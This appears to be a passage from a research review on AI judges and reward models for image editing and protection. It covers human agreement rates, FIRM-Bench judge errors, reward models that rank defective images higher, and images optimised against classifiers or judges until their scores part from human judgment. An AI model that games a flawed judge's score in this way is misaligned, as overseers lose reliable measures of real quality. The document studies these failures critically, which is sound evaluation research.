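When the researchers used a robust ResNet-50 to push pictures away from their original class, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When they pushed pictures toward a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had no such targeted effect, and blending in a real photograph of the target within the same budget had almost none. The researchers corrected these rates for inattention, which they measured by asking participants to identify simple circles and triangles.

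Unlike Elsayed and colleagues' result, this one did not depend on a brief glimpse. In follow-up tests, people failed to see the original animal about equally often at all viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Many of these pictures are closer to counterfactual images than to adversarial examples, since people see the new class too.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which pictures made with robust networks altered activity in the visual cortex of non-human primates. In one from 2026, robust networks gave stronger control over neural activity than ordinary ones. These experiments support the idea that robust networks and primates share some visual features, but they do not repeat the test in which people named the target animal.

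### Agreement on whether protection worked

Human tests take time and money, so many researchers use AI judges instead. To validate the Immunization Success Rate, Dong and colleagues had three people and two versions of Gemini 2.5 assess 150 edits of protected pictures. Each judged whether the edit failed to match the instruction, whether the picture was badly damaged, and whether the protection succeeded overall.

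| Who is compared | Mismatch with the instruction | Damage | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| AI judges with each other | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| People with AI judges | 73% | 72% | 74% |

On overall success, the AI judges agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. But 76% is not a demanding standard, because two raters who mostly say "success" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

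$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If each rater calls 65% of the cases successes, two raters would agree by chance $0.65^2 + 0.35^2$, or 54.5%, of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, would then be 0.47 between people and 0.43 between people and AI judges. Even people would agree only moderately about whether the protection had worked.

People agreed with each other 84% of the time on whether an edit failed to match its instruction, but they agreed with the AI judges only 73% of the time. This gap doesn't show in the overall verdict, because the protection counts as successful if the edit either misses the instruction or damages the picture. If a person thinks an edit missed the instruction but left the picture undamaged, and the AI judge thinks it followed the instruction but damaged the picture, they disagree on both questions but agree that the protection worked. The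 73% figure is more relevant for anyone who needs to know whether the requested change is present.

Requiring both AI judges to report a success removes errors that only one of them makes. But both are versions of Gemini 2.5, so they may share errors that this rule cannot remove.

### Errors in grading edits

Zhao and colleagues built FIRM-Bench to measure how far an AI judge's ratings are from those of human experts. Its editing part has 301 ratings of execution and 256 of consistency, each from 1 to 5. The researchers balanced the examples so that each score is about equally common. The table gives each judge's average error, the average distance between its rating and the human one.

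| Judge | Execution | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| Always answering 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The last row is a baseline that always answers 3. If the human ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, its average error is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5, or 1.2. GPT-4o's consistency ratings were barely better than this baseline, but its execution ratings were clearly informative. Model size did not help much, since the largest Qwen model was worse at rating execution than the smallest.

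Consistency is probably harder to rate because the instruction specifies what should change but doesn't list everything that should stay the same. A judge can check "remove the earrings" by looking at the ears, but it has to compare the two pictures in detail to notice that the necklace has also changed colour.

Zhao and colleagues observed that models often miss details when asked to rate pictures but include them when asked to describe the pictures. To create training examples for FIRM-Edit-8B, they had one model list both the obvious and the minor differences between the source and the edit. They then gave this list, both pictures and the instruction to a model that produced the ratings. The changed necklace is already on the list when the model produces a rating, so the rating depends less on a general impression.

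FIRM-Edit-8B is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 370,000 examples made this way. Its average error fell from 1.12 to 0.73 for consistency and from 0.66 to 0.53 for execution. Consistency improved more, as one would expect if listing differences helps a judge notice unrequested changes. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the lists from the benefit of so much specialised training. A list can also omit or invent a change, in which case the rating is based on an inaccurate description.

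### Ties and wrong choices on damaged pictures

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognise visible defects such as duplicated limbs. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one defective picture for the same prompt. A reward model scored 1 for ranking the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for ranking the defective one higher.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Score |
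|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| HPS (human preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM (match with the prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO (object detection) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (defects) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Because ties count as half, the scores do not show how often a model rated the clean picture higher. Grounding DINO scored 58% but rated the clean picture higher in only 23% of the pairs. When it gave the two pictures different scores, it was right 78% of the time, nearly as often as ArtifactReward, the purpose-built judge behind Hong and colleagues' artifact penalty. Grounding DINO's main weakness is that it usually detects the requested objects equally well in both pictures.

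In training, a reward that scores defective and sound pictures equally does not discourage defects, while one that ranks defective pictures higher encourages them. MANIQA ranked the defective picture higher in 60% of the pairs, although it is meant to measure image quality.

ArtifactReward's 80% may be too high if the test pairs overlap with the roughly 200 labelled pictures that Hong and colleagues used to refine its question. The test also covers defects, not content, so a flawless photograph of a dog would pass even if the prompt had asked for a cat.

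### Images optimised against the judge

An agreement rate is an average over the pictures in a test. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of typical edits is still wrong about 5% of them. An optimiser that raises the judge's score moves away from typical edits and towards whatever the judge rates highly, which can include that 5% and pictures unlike any in the test. Dong and colleagues' perturbations targeted the image editor, not Gemini, and FIRM-Bench uses outputs that popular editors had already produced, so neither test measures how a judge performs when an optimiser targets its score directly.

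Reznik and colleagues ran a test of this kind on robust image classifiers. They took two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and assigned them different classes, $A$ and $B$, such as lion and race car. A program then searched BigGAN's latent codes for a picture $x$ that minimised

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

This sum is small only when each classifier is confident in its own assigned class, so a person choosing between the two labels can agree with only one classifier. The researchers made 1,008 such pictures with four classifiers. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture.

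| How the answer was predicted | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|
| Majority of the other people who saw the picture | 85.0–86.8% |
| Classifier, pictures optimised against it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Same classifiers, pictures optimised against others | 64.6–72.0% |

Exactly one of the two targeted classifiers agrees with each answer, so the average agreement across the four classifiers has to be 50%. The finding is that none of them did much better than the others. In a simulation, a classifier that really predicted people's choices would have agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, even on pictures optimised against it. But people rejected each classifier's label about half the time, although the search had raised the classifier's confidence in that label. The result was much the same for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

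The four classifiers did badly when choosing between two classes, even though they had correctly labelled between 71.0% and 79.7% of a sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs when choosing from 1,000. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had not been used to make the pictures, were more reliable. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the classifiers that were more resistant to attacks did not tend to agree more closely with people.

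AI judges that answer in text work differently from these classifiers, so the percentages do not apply to them, but they can fail in the same way. In the experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues where training penalised only unwanted changes, the vision-language model used as the judge detected no unwanted changes in pictures that had become noise.

A direct check would have people rate high-scoring pictures produced after the optimisation and compare their ratings with the judge's. In Zhao and colleagues' training curves, rewards stayed higher when general-purpose Qwen3-VL models judged the edits than when FIRM-Edit-8B did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose models overlooked small changes. But each judge's rewards were used to train a different editor, so without human ratings of the finished edits, the curves can't show whether the higher rewards came from better edits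 or a more lenient judge.
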